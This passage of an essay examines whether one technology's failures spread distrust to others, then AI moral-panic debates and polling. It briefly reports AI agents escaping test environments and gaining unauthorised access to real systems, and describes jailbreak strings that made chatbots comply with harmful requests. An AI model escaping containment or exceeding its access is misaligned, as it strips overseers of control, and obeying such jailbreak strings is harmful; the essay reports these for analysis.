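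Closing reactors in the belief that they were deadlier than the alternatives was therefore a mistake wherever coal or gas replaced them. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's closures had led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. But people also oppose nuclear power because reactors are expensive, their waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, and accidents can force people from their homes, as Fukushima did to some 150,000. Comparing death rates does not answer those objections.

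### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European alarm over genetically modified (GM) food began without a GM food disaster. In February 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. The following month, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably passed to people who ate beef. The first large shipments of American GM soya reached Europe that autumn.

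BSE had spread through cattle feed containing the remains of other cattle, and had nothing to do with altering genes. But in Britain the ministry that had vouched for beef was now vouching for GM crops. In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found his experiments badly flawed, but by early 1999 newspapers were already campaigning against "Frankenstein foods". Supermarkets withdrew the purée that year, though its recipe had not changed.

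From late 1998 until 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. In a 2010 survey for the European Commission, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and no member country had a majority in favour. A Commission review the same year, covering 130 research projects, concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The American National Academies of Sciences reached a similar conclusion about food safety in 2016.

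It was reasonable to distrust officials who had been wrong about beef, and that distrust justified asking for independent tests. But it was not evidence that the crops were dangerous, and it was a poor reason to ignore independent tests once they existed. Some opponents also objected to the power of seed companies or to weedkillers used with the crops, and food safety studies do not address those objections.

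The distrust did not extend to medicine. Most people with diabetes who inject insulin use a kind made by genetically modified microbes, and Europeans in the same surveys generally supported medical uses of gene technology. The method was similar, but patients could see what the medicine was for, while shoppers gained little from GM soya. People could evidently judge uses of the technology separately when the use mattered to them.

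### Why flying survives its crashes

People who see a plane crash on the news mostly still board their flights the next day, even though a crash has nearly every feature that should set off spillover. It is sudden, horrifying and beyond the passengers' control, and television repeats the pictures for days.

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, regulators grounded that model worldwide for more than a year and a half. Passengers kept flying on other aircraft, and global air traffic grew by about 4 per cent in 2019. Blame fell on Boeing, on a piece of flight-control software, and on the officials who had approved it.

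Several things probably kept the blame from spreading to flying as a whole. Most regular travellers have landed safely many times, and one distant crash is little evidence against their own experience. Investigators recover the flight recorders and publish a cause, so the public can fear that cause rather than flying in general. Passengers can tell one airline or model from another, and regulators can ground one without grounding the rest. People who have to cross an ocean in a day also have no alternative to flying.

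A technology is unlikely to survive even one spectacular failure if people have a good substitute for it. In 1937 the German airship *Hindenburg* burned in New Jersey, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. Most of those aboard survived, but the disaster ended passenger travel by airship. Travellers could already take a ship, and aeroplanes were about to offer regular Atlantic crossings, so airships might have died out soon anyway.

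After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on American roads in the following year as a result. Travellers eventually returned to flying.

### Experiments on AI

We can't tell from history whether AI is more prone to spillover than other things, because past cases differ in too many ways. Experimenters can instead change a single detail of a story and see how people react.

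*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 Americans read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky would miscalculate. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

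The gap is 0.36 of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader of the story about the algorithm would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if the story made no difference. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology. In the other experiments it was mostly between 0.3 and 0.65 of a standard deviation.

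Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are all alike. Participants rated algorithms as more alike than people, and those ratings statistically accounted for most of the gap. Scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference. When the researchers told participants that the states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common, the gap shrank to 0.19 points on the seven-point scale, too small to distinguish from chance. It also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

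In another experiment, after a scandal over wrongly calculated benefits, participants rated a similar failure by another algorithm at 5.14, by another person at 4.46 and by another brand at 4.21. People who were already uneasy about new technology generalised more, so spillover partly reflects distrust that existed before the failure.

Every group in the main experiments read about a failure, so the results show that algorithms fared worse than people after bad news, but not how much of the pessimism came from the news. Generalising from one state's algorithm to another's is also more reasonable than Longoni and colleagues allow. They call it unwarranted because agencies build their own systems or hire different firms, but the real Arkansas system was based on a tool from interRAI, a research network whose assessment methods other states also used. Although some of the mistakes were peculiar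 to Arkansas, a reader who suspected Kentucky's algorithm had better grounds than one who suspected an unrelated clerk.

Moral blame can also spread from one assistant to others of its kind. For *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about a chatbot or human assistant who either followed the rules or deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. A chatbot's bad behaviour lowered people's opinion of chatbot assistants about as much as a human's lowered their opinion of human assistants.

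In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about AIs and humans in general. Participants who read that Ezal the AI had misbehaved rated AIs in general as more likely to act immorally than those who read the harmless version did (3.61 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale). When Ezal was human, the ratings of humans in general were 4.15 and 4.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

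What Manoli and colleagues call a double standard has a more charitable explanation. Everyone had known thousands of humans but few people had known many AIs, so one bad story should barely change their opinion of humans and should change their opinion of AIs more. Even after the story, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally. They gave their ratings minutes after one invented story, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted a month.

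Later experiments suggest that this spillover has limits. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed between tasks. People who ended one task with an estimate of its accuracy ten points higher began the next with an estimate three to four points higher, so they carried over about a third of what they had concluded, good or bad. Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would have started afresh, but some carry-over seems sensible because the same assistant did all three tasks. They also cite work by Richardson and colleagues on a "one bad apple" effect, in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

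*How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes experiments in which people inferred too much from an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy. A person who cannot count the letters in a word probably cannot do much else, but a program may fail at this and do well on harder tasks. Absurd errors, which are also the ones people share, can therefore make a system seem less capable than it is.

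Sometimes the AI escapes blame altogether. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician working with AI support. When the technician failed, trust in the technician fell on all three measures, while trust in the AI did not measurably change. The study did not test whether the two results differed reliably, but the pattern matches Longoni's finding about human oversight. A person in charge may protect the AI's reputation by taking the blame, whether or not the software was at fault.

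Crashes involving self-driving cars have had mixed effects on the technology as a whole. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, according to surveys by the motoring organisation AAA. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up the business, but Cruise's rival Waymo kept carrying passengers in the city and expanded to others. The public distinguished between companies less clearly than regulators did, and AAA still found about six in ten drivers afraid in 2025.

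### The cost of the label

Labelling something as AI can lower people's opinion of it even when nothing has gone wrong. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). People read a poem or a short piece of fiction, usually written by ChatGPT, and were told that its author was either an AI or a human. Those told it was by an AI rated the same text lower. The average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, published by Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg teaches.

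One experiment used winning stories from a writing competition to rule out weak writing as the explanation. According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, the 1,572 readers rated the stories about 0.39 points lower when they believed an AI had written them, and lower by almost exactly the same amount when they believed a person had used AI to help. Describing the AI as a tool, or giving it a name and a face, did not reliably reduce this penalty. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, but across the series of experiments it persisted regardless of the kind of text.

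The results varied across the 16 experiments. In one, with 2,755 readers, the label lowered enjoyment but had no significant effect on ratings of creativity or quality. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reported no meaningful effect. The penalty is small enough that a single study may not detect it, and the last experiment dates from June 2024.

Studies have found similar penalties for other products. Dejan's compilation includes a study of more than 1,000 American adults in which adding the words "artificial intelligence" to a product description made people less willing to buy the product in every category tested. In another, listeners preferred AI-made songs until they learned that AI had made them.

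None of these experiments involved a harm, so they cannot show that scandals caused the penalty. Raj and colleagues found that readers marked the texts down largely because the writing seemed less authentic, and someone who wants a poem about grief to come from a person who has grieved is not making a mistake about AI. The experiments do show that the label alone affects judgement. Spam filters and camera autofocus also depend on machine learning, but hardly anyone calls them AI, so they avoid the penalty and do nothing to improve AI's reputation.

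### When one failure is evidence about others

Spillover seems most likely when people know a technology mainly from the news, think its varieties are all alike, already distrust it and gain little from it. It seems less likely when they use it themselves, when investigators name a specific cause, or when regulators can remove one product. The AI experiments directly support only two remedies, which are telling people that the systems differ and putting a person in charge of the decision. The evidence for the other conditions comes from historical cases in which many things changed at once.

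Preventing spillover is not always desirable, however, because one failure can be good evidence about others. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how the failure came to light. Suppose the makers of a new product are equally likely to be careful, so that 1 product in 100 is dangerous, or careless, so that 1 in 10 is. An inspector tests one product at random and finds it dangerous. That result is ten times as likely if the makers are careless, so the odds that they are careless rise from even to ten to one, and the chance that the next product is dangerous rises from 5.5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

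Suppose there are 1,000 products, and a reporter looks for one that has hurt somebody. If the makers were careful, about ten of the products would be dangerous, and if they were careless, about a hundred would be. The reporter would almost certainly find a case either way, so the story gives readers almost no reason to change their minds about the makers. Most people hear about AI failures through stories selected this way. The share of products that fail would be much more informative.

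Generalising is also reasonable when investigators find a cause that other products share. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island. Operators turned down the emergency cooling too early, as those at Three Mile Island later did, but corrected the error in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that it could happen again, yet no adequate instructions reached the Three Mile Island operators before their accident. Alarm about every plant of that design would have been warranted, as would alarm about an industry with no reliable way of passing on such warnings.

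AI products often share flaws, because many of them run on a few underlying models and companies train their models in similar ways. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues constructed strings of odd text that made freely available models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. They worked for about 88 per cent of the test requests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but for only about 2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2. The weakness was common enough to justify suspicion of other chatbots, but each still needed its own test because the success rates varied so much.

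Products can also be linked by the company that makes them. If a firm ignored warnings about one product, people have reason to examine its other products, whatever technology they use. If a companion chatbot harmed a child because it didn't check users' ages, that finding is relevant to every companion chatbot without an age check, but not to other kinds of AI products.

Assigning blame too narrowly can be as dangerous as blaming a whole technology. After the first 737 MAX crash, attention turned to the Indonesian airline's maintenance and pilots. The American regulator estimated that, without a fix, the model could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crash killed 157 people less than five months after the first.

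## Who raises the alarm about AI and who calls it a panic

Most people who argue over AI gain something if the public becomes more alarmed, or less, just as Boeing benefited when people first blamed the airline and its pilots for the 737 MAX crashes. Frightening stories bring newspapers readers, and popular causes bring politicians votes. Campaigners need donors, and companies need investors. A motive does not make a claim false, as the Luddites showed, but it is a good reason to separate what people have shown from what they merely assert.

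### News media and politicians

Moral panic theory gives the press the main role at the start of a panic, and most writers assume that frightening coverage frightens people, but few have tested this. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested it for ChatGPT in the Netherlands during 2023, the year after its release. They expected coverage to grow and become more negative, and public opinion to follow. They also expected people whose newspapers were more negative about ChatGPT to become more negative themselves.

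Researchers collected 2,056 articles published by eleven Dutch news organisations between January and October, and used a language model to rate each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. Over the same months they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times, with 1,212 usable respondents at the start and 750 at the end. For each respondent, they combined how often that person read each outlet with how much, and how negatively, the outlet had written about ChatGPT in the previous four weeks.

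News coverage made more people aware of ChatGPT. The share of the survey panel who had heard of it rose from 56 to 88 per cent. Among those who had not yet heard of it, people with heavy exposure to the coverage had a 54 per cent chance of learning about it by the next survey, against 45 per cent for people with light exposure. The proportion of negative sentences in the coverage fell. Respondents rated whether ChatGPT would make society worse or better on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was slightly pessimistic throughout, at 3.58 in the first survey, 3.32 in the spring and 3.59 at the end. Reading more negative coverage had no detectable effect on these views. The estimated effect was a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the margin of error rules out anything much larger than a tenth.

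Dubèl and colleagues found no sign of a panic, so they could not observe what newspapers do during one. Their panel was not a probability sample, and they asked about reading habits only once. They suggest a panic might still come when effects on children become more apparent. Their data end in October 2023, before American parents began suing chatbot companies over their children's deaths. The study is good evidence against the idea that press coverage alone can turn people against a new technology, but it cannot rule out that a shocking case would have that effect.

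Newspapers can profit from excitement as well as fear. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied company websites, interviews with prominent Silicon Valley figures and *New York Times* articles, and concluded that technology leaders and a media frenzy together built up the hype around ChatGPT.

Politicians can also gain from raising the alarm or dismissing it. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, spoke at the same event against AI in Washington. Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, treats this as evidence that both parties had found a scapegoat before the November elections. President Trump dismissed the alarm that week as a "hoax", and Hammer, a conservative columnist, praised him for resisting public opinion. But dismissing the alarm suited Trump's policy, just as raising it suited Sanders's,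 because the Trump administration wanted American companies to stay ahead of China.

### Is the industry raising the alarm itself?

In November 2026, Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix applied moral panic theory to AI in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* They argued that much of the anger at AI has good causes but the wrong target. Protesters, they said, attack "AI" as if it were one powerful thing, which is also how AI companies want people to see it.

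Their argument begins with the word "AI", which can mean a computing method, a single model, an application, a data centre or a machine that nobody has built. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and they doubt that the things the word covers share any common nature. Researchers coined the term in the 1950s, partly to attract funding for a summer workshop. Luccioni and LaCroix give an example of the confusion it causes. In 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an interviewer that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The programs that help most with climate research are mainly small predictive ones, but large language models are driving the construction of data centres. Because both are called AI, people can use the benefits of the small programs to justify building data centres for the large models. The shared label probably also makes spillover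 easier, as the experiments by Longoni and colleagues suggest.

This part of the argument is persuasive, except for Luccioni and LaCroix's conclusion that any policy meant to govern "AI" must fail. "Drug" is just as loose a word, covering aspirin, caffeine and heroin, and governments regulate drugs by sorting them into classes. Luccioni and LaCroix also welcome a rule in the European Union's AI Act, a general law with a general definition of AI. The rule, in force since August 2026, requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and they report that it led OpenAI and Anthropic to follow Google in watermarking text. People who warn of catastrophe also tend to be specific about what they fear, a system more capable than humans at most tasks. Whether or when it will arrive is disputed, but the description is clear enough to argue about.

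Luccioni and LaCroix contrast the people sounding the alarm about AI with those in Cohen's account, where editors, bishops and politicians condemned young people they had no connection to. The most prominent people warning of AI catastrophe are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They call their own creation a danger to humanity while asking for money, electricity and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does. Luccioni and LaCroix call this an inversion of the classic panic, with an imaginary machine as the folk devil instead of a despised group of people.

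Several heads of AI companies signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many academics signed it too, and Luccioni and LaCroix mention open letters signed by thousands of researchers and policymakers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already published a book-length case for this fear in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. Some founders set up their companies partly because of the fear. This history is at least as consistent with people fearing the technology and building it anyway as it is with a sales campaign.

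The inversion also applies to only part of the public anger. Chief executives did not organise the residents who oppose data centres or the illustrators who have lost work, and Luccioni and LaCroix describe these groups' complaints as a response to real harm. That leaves the fear of catastrophe, which could be a panic only if it is greater than the danger warrants. Luccioni and LaCroix call the feared machine fictional without estimating how likely it is, although the expert forecasts described earlier put the chance of a catastrophe well above zero.

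### Warnings as advertising

Luccioni and LaCroix attribute the warnings to what companies gain from them. Warning that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful, and therefore valuable. Fear can also lead to licensing and other costly rules that large companies can afford but small rivals cannot.

They do not measure whether fear sells. Hammer, who also blames company heads for fanning the panic, thinks it is such a bad sales strategy that Harvard Business School should teach the case as a warning. The experiments on the AI label support him on consumers. Investors may react differently, which researchers could test by tracking share prices and fundraising after prominent warnings. Some warnings have a legal explanation. One of the headlines that Luccioni and LaCroix collect is about existential risks in a filing by Anthropic, and American law requires a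 company selling shares to the public to list the serious risks.

The effect of regulation depends on its design, as Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge. Requiring every developer to hold a licence would protect the large companies, while a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power mostly burdens them. The American executive order of 2023 required reports only on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which exempted small developers.

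Their theory is weakest at explaining insiders who make sacrifices to speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before his shares in the company were due to vest. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, an article for the Greek edition of HuffPost, counts nine other researchers who resigned and issued warnings. People rarely give up money to advertise a company they are leaving, so these resignations are good evidence of sincerity. They are much weaker evidence that the danger is real, because people have also given up careers for false prophecies, and a list of those who quit leaves out colleagues who considered the same facts and stayed. Those colleagues did, however, have a financial reason to stay.

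A warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. Coxon's claim that the companies would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything" could have come from a sales pitch, but he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, which a salesman would have left out.

The critics' case is stronger against companies than against individuals. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. A company that drops such a pledge but keeps warning about the risks gives people reason to question the purpose of its warnings. However, some of Anthropic's own staff have criticized it. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that one employee, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon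 and said that the company had no plan yet, an awkward admission while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that fear of AI escaping human control draws attention away from what companies are doing now, including AI's use of electricity and water, its effect on workers and its use of other people's writing and pictures. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly argues that sixty years of AI research have produced none of the conditions for catastrophe, such as strategic misalignment, while job losses and concentrated power are already visible. The claim about catastrophe became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

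The claim about distraction is easier to test, because part of it concerns what ordinary people worry about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human survival, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, some read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do. If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should care less about immediate harms.

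The items increased fear of catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

| Question about immediate harms | First time asked | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1 to 5) | up 0.18 | up 0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | up 0.36 | up 0.07 |
| How serious would they be? (1 to 10) | down 0.42 | up 0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is what the critics predicted, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not recur in June, when they repeated the question with a larger American sample. Of the six changes, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones, whatever they had read. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

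However, a respondent can rate every harm as serious without having to choose between them, as a parliament with limited time or a foundation with limited money must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments provide little evidence about funding, expertise or what regulators choose to study, where distraction would do more damage. Five short news items are also little exposure compared with years of coverage.

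The events of autumn 2026 offer a rough test of the claim that talk of extinction draws political attention away from local harms. Warnings of extinction had their largest audience yet, but Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the November elections. San Francisco passed a moratorium on building data centres in October. Nobody knows how much more attention local harms would have received without the warnings, but the warnings clearly did not keep those harms out of politics.

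Luccioni and LaCroix have a better example of distraction in how companies talk about accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and gained access to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object that calling the agents "rogue" made a corporate security failure sound like a machine's whim. They are right that ordinary negligence and computer security law should apply. But calling an animal dangerous does not excuse its owner when it gets out. Similarly, if a company has said for years that its systems might evade control, a court has more reason to ask why it did not contain them.

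### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, put the reach of his posts at more than 100 million overnight. X counts how often it displays a post, so fewer people probably saw them. The next day Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

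Commentators began to doubt the story within two days. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. But a senator who already wants a law will use any helpful news, so the timing does not show that the two sides coordinated.

Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, argued that a warning from an unknown researcher had spread too quickly to be spontaneous. She quoted the physicist Andrew Côté, who called nearly every recent moral panic "a politically funded operation". Speed is poor evidence of a planned campaign, because posts on social networks often spread in hours without one. Her examples of earlier waves of hysteria included climate change, for which the scientific evidence is very strong. If her method of spotting manufactured panics also picks out climate change, it can't be used to distinguish false alarms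 from true ones.

Ben Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AI with general intelligence. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) wrote that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the companies, and that he then chose when to speak out with help from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. Goertzel still thought Coxon's fear was sincere. If he is right, the popular story of a programmer who suddenly saw the danger is misleading, and readers should treat Coxon as an advocate, though this would not change whether his claims about the companies are true.

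The technology news site Pirate Wires made the most concrete allegation later that month, in a post reproduced as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026). Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety campaigners, was booking his interviews. One of them said the firm had also arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known campaigner, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. If the sources are right, Coxon's denial was misleading and safety groups had prepared to take advantage of his resignation. That would be a fair reason to trust him less where the public has only his word.

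Safety groups gain attention, donations and influence from a successful alarm, and like companies and charities they pay professionals for publicity. Paying for publicity would not show that anyone had invented the danger. A public relations firm ran the publicity against Alar, a chemical used on apples, when officials already wanted it off the market.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, attributed the reaction to the state of public opinion in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He argued that the public had been less receptive to earlier warnings, and that the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's results in mathematics had changed this by September. He believed that Coxon did not expect the reaction, but the Pirate Wires report casts doubt on this. His main point still holds, because publicists can book interviews but cannot produce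 100 million views, and the earlier resignations had attracted far less notice.

Hammer called it "quite a sea change in less than a year" that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. But the earlier poll he used for comparison had asked whether people favoured data centres, so the two polls cannot show that opinion on either question has changed.

These theories also contradict one another. Luccioni and LaCroix think alarm about catastrophe serves the AI companies, while Thorne and Goertzel think campaigners use it against the companies. All of these theories rely heavily on who stood to benefit, but so many people stood to benefit from Coxon's resignation that this could support almost any theory.

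### "Panic" as an answer to critics

People who defend AI also have something to gain from calling criticism a panic, because it lets them dismiss critics without answering them. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), the think tank behind the "tech panic cycle", describes panic about a technology as spreading when alarmists win over policymakers, older industries that feel threatened join in, and journalists write sensational stories. That account has no obvious place for engineers who fear what they are building.

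Scholars can also use the word "panic" carelessly. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) calls the fear of human extinction "clearly exaggerated" but gives no estimate of the risk. It also has a table that contrasts panic with constructive concern. The panic column includes facial recognition that misidentifies people because of their race, a fault that researchers have documented and that has contributed to wrongful arrests. The constructive column differs mainly in proposing solutions, so the table would treat a complaint about a wrongful arrest as panic unless it came with a proposed fix.

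An essay in The Philosophical Salon uses Drotner's idea of a media panic to explain the alarm over teenagers and chatbots. It says the teenagers' attachment to a chatbot was a symptom of existing troubles, not the root cause of their distress. That may be true in a given case, but the evidence would have to come from medical and other records, not from the history of past alarm over comic books.

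Andy Masley, in *An armchair diagnosis of the chatbot moral panic*, sympathises with people who fear that AI is too powerful and with people who think companies have oversold it. His target is a third group, who believe that chatbots are useless, that they could not produce anything of value even in principle, and that there is something evil about them. He finds these beliefs contradictory, since a useless thing can hardly be very evil. He attributes them to status, suggesting that many people judge an idea by who holds it and read certain authors in order to become the kind of person who reads them. In his view, such people find chatbots both worthless and threatening because chatbots supply information with no admired person attached.

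The beliefs are less contradictory than Masley thinks. A quack doctor is useless and does harm because patients trust him. Someone may also think it wrong to train a program on writers' work without permission, however well the program performs. Masley's theory rests on conversations, many of them at parties, and would explain enthusiasm for chatbots just as easily, since early adopters enjoy status too. He acknowledges that his confidence is low and that, by comparing his critics to a friend who joined a cult, he is judging people instead of their claims, as he accuses them of doing. The useful part of the essay is a test of whether people worry far more about a problem with chatbots than about similar problems with other online tools. The test needs no psychology, and anyone can apply it to a particular complaint, such as the electricity that a single question uses.

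Audrey Watters, who writes critically about technology in schools, objects to the term "moral panic". In *Moral Panic, Moral Imagination*, she argues that using it treats anyone with a moral position as a reactionary who ignores science, and reassures everyone else that there is nothing to look into. Her counter-example is Pope Leo XIV, who criticises AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical of some 40,000 words. It argues from the dignity of workers, as Leo XIII did when he wrote about industrial labour in 1891, and warns that AI can leave workers less skilled and under constant surveillance.

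The encyclical is a good answer to the view that critics of AI are merely hysterical, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular alarm is accurate. Bishops joined in moralising about the Mods and Rockers, and a thoughtful letter can repeat a wrong figure. Watters is right that people often use the word "panic" in place of an argument, but some alarms do fit the word. One example is the claim that 50,000 children had been kidnapped, which critics challenged by counting the children.

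## What polls show about opinion of AI

The columnist who described a "sea change" in American opinion of AI had compared answers to two different questions. Following one question over several years is more reliable, and pollsters have repeated a few questions about AI since 2021. The answers bear on three of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic: how much concern there is, how widely people share it, and whether it flares up and dies down. They cannot show whether the concern exceeds the harm, because they do not measure the harm. Most of the polls are American.

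### Samples, middle answers and strong feelings

For a probability sample, pollsters draw people at random from the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of being selected. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, uses a panel of this kind. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), NORC picks households at random from a national list and contacts them by post, email, telephone or in person.

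Anyone can join an opt-in panel, usually for a small reward, and the results can be misleading. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American institute, put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed.

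Some people hurry through opt-in surveys and tick answers almost at random. Suppose one respondent in ten does this on a question with two possible answers. A view that nobody holds will seem to have 5 per cent support, while a view that 60 per cent of the careful respondents hold will come out at 59 per cent. Opt-in polls therefore mislead most about rare opinions. They may also attract people who spend more time online and use AI more than the general public.

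Roser compared five American surveys that used probability samples and left out polls that did not. Four of the five can be compared using figures from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey, 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
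|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about AI's growing use in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's effect on the country over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Whether AI will do more harm or good in their daily lives | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

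More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the margin varied widely. Critics outnumbered enthusiasts by nearly six to one in Pew's figures and by only about three to two in Quinnipiac's. Much of the difference probably arose because Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, while Quinnipiac offered no middle answer. The two found similar shares of negative people, but Quinnipiac found almost four times as many positive ones. Many of those who chose Pew's middle answer might have leaned towards "more good" if they had had to choose, though the questions differed in other ways too.

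Polls count both mild unease and the belief that AI is a disaster as negative, so the strength of feeling matters as well as its direction. In an October Ipsos survey for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 17 per cent called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2 per cent "extremely good". In Annenberg's summer survey, 21 per cent expected a very negative effect on the country. By these measures, about a fifth of American adults are committed opponents of AI.

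Mild concern is far more common, and it can go together with enthusiasm. When Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately in March, 80 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 per cent very or somewhat excited. These add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of Americans were both.

### Five years of concern

Pew has the longest series of polls. Every year since 2021, it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It varies the order of the first two answers between respondents to avoid favoring either one. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age.

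| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
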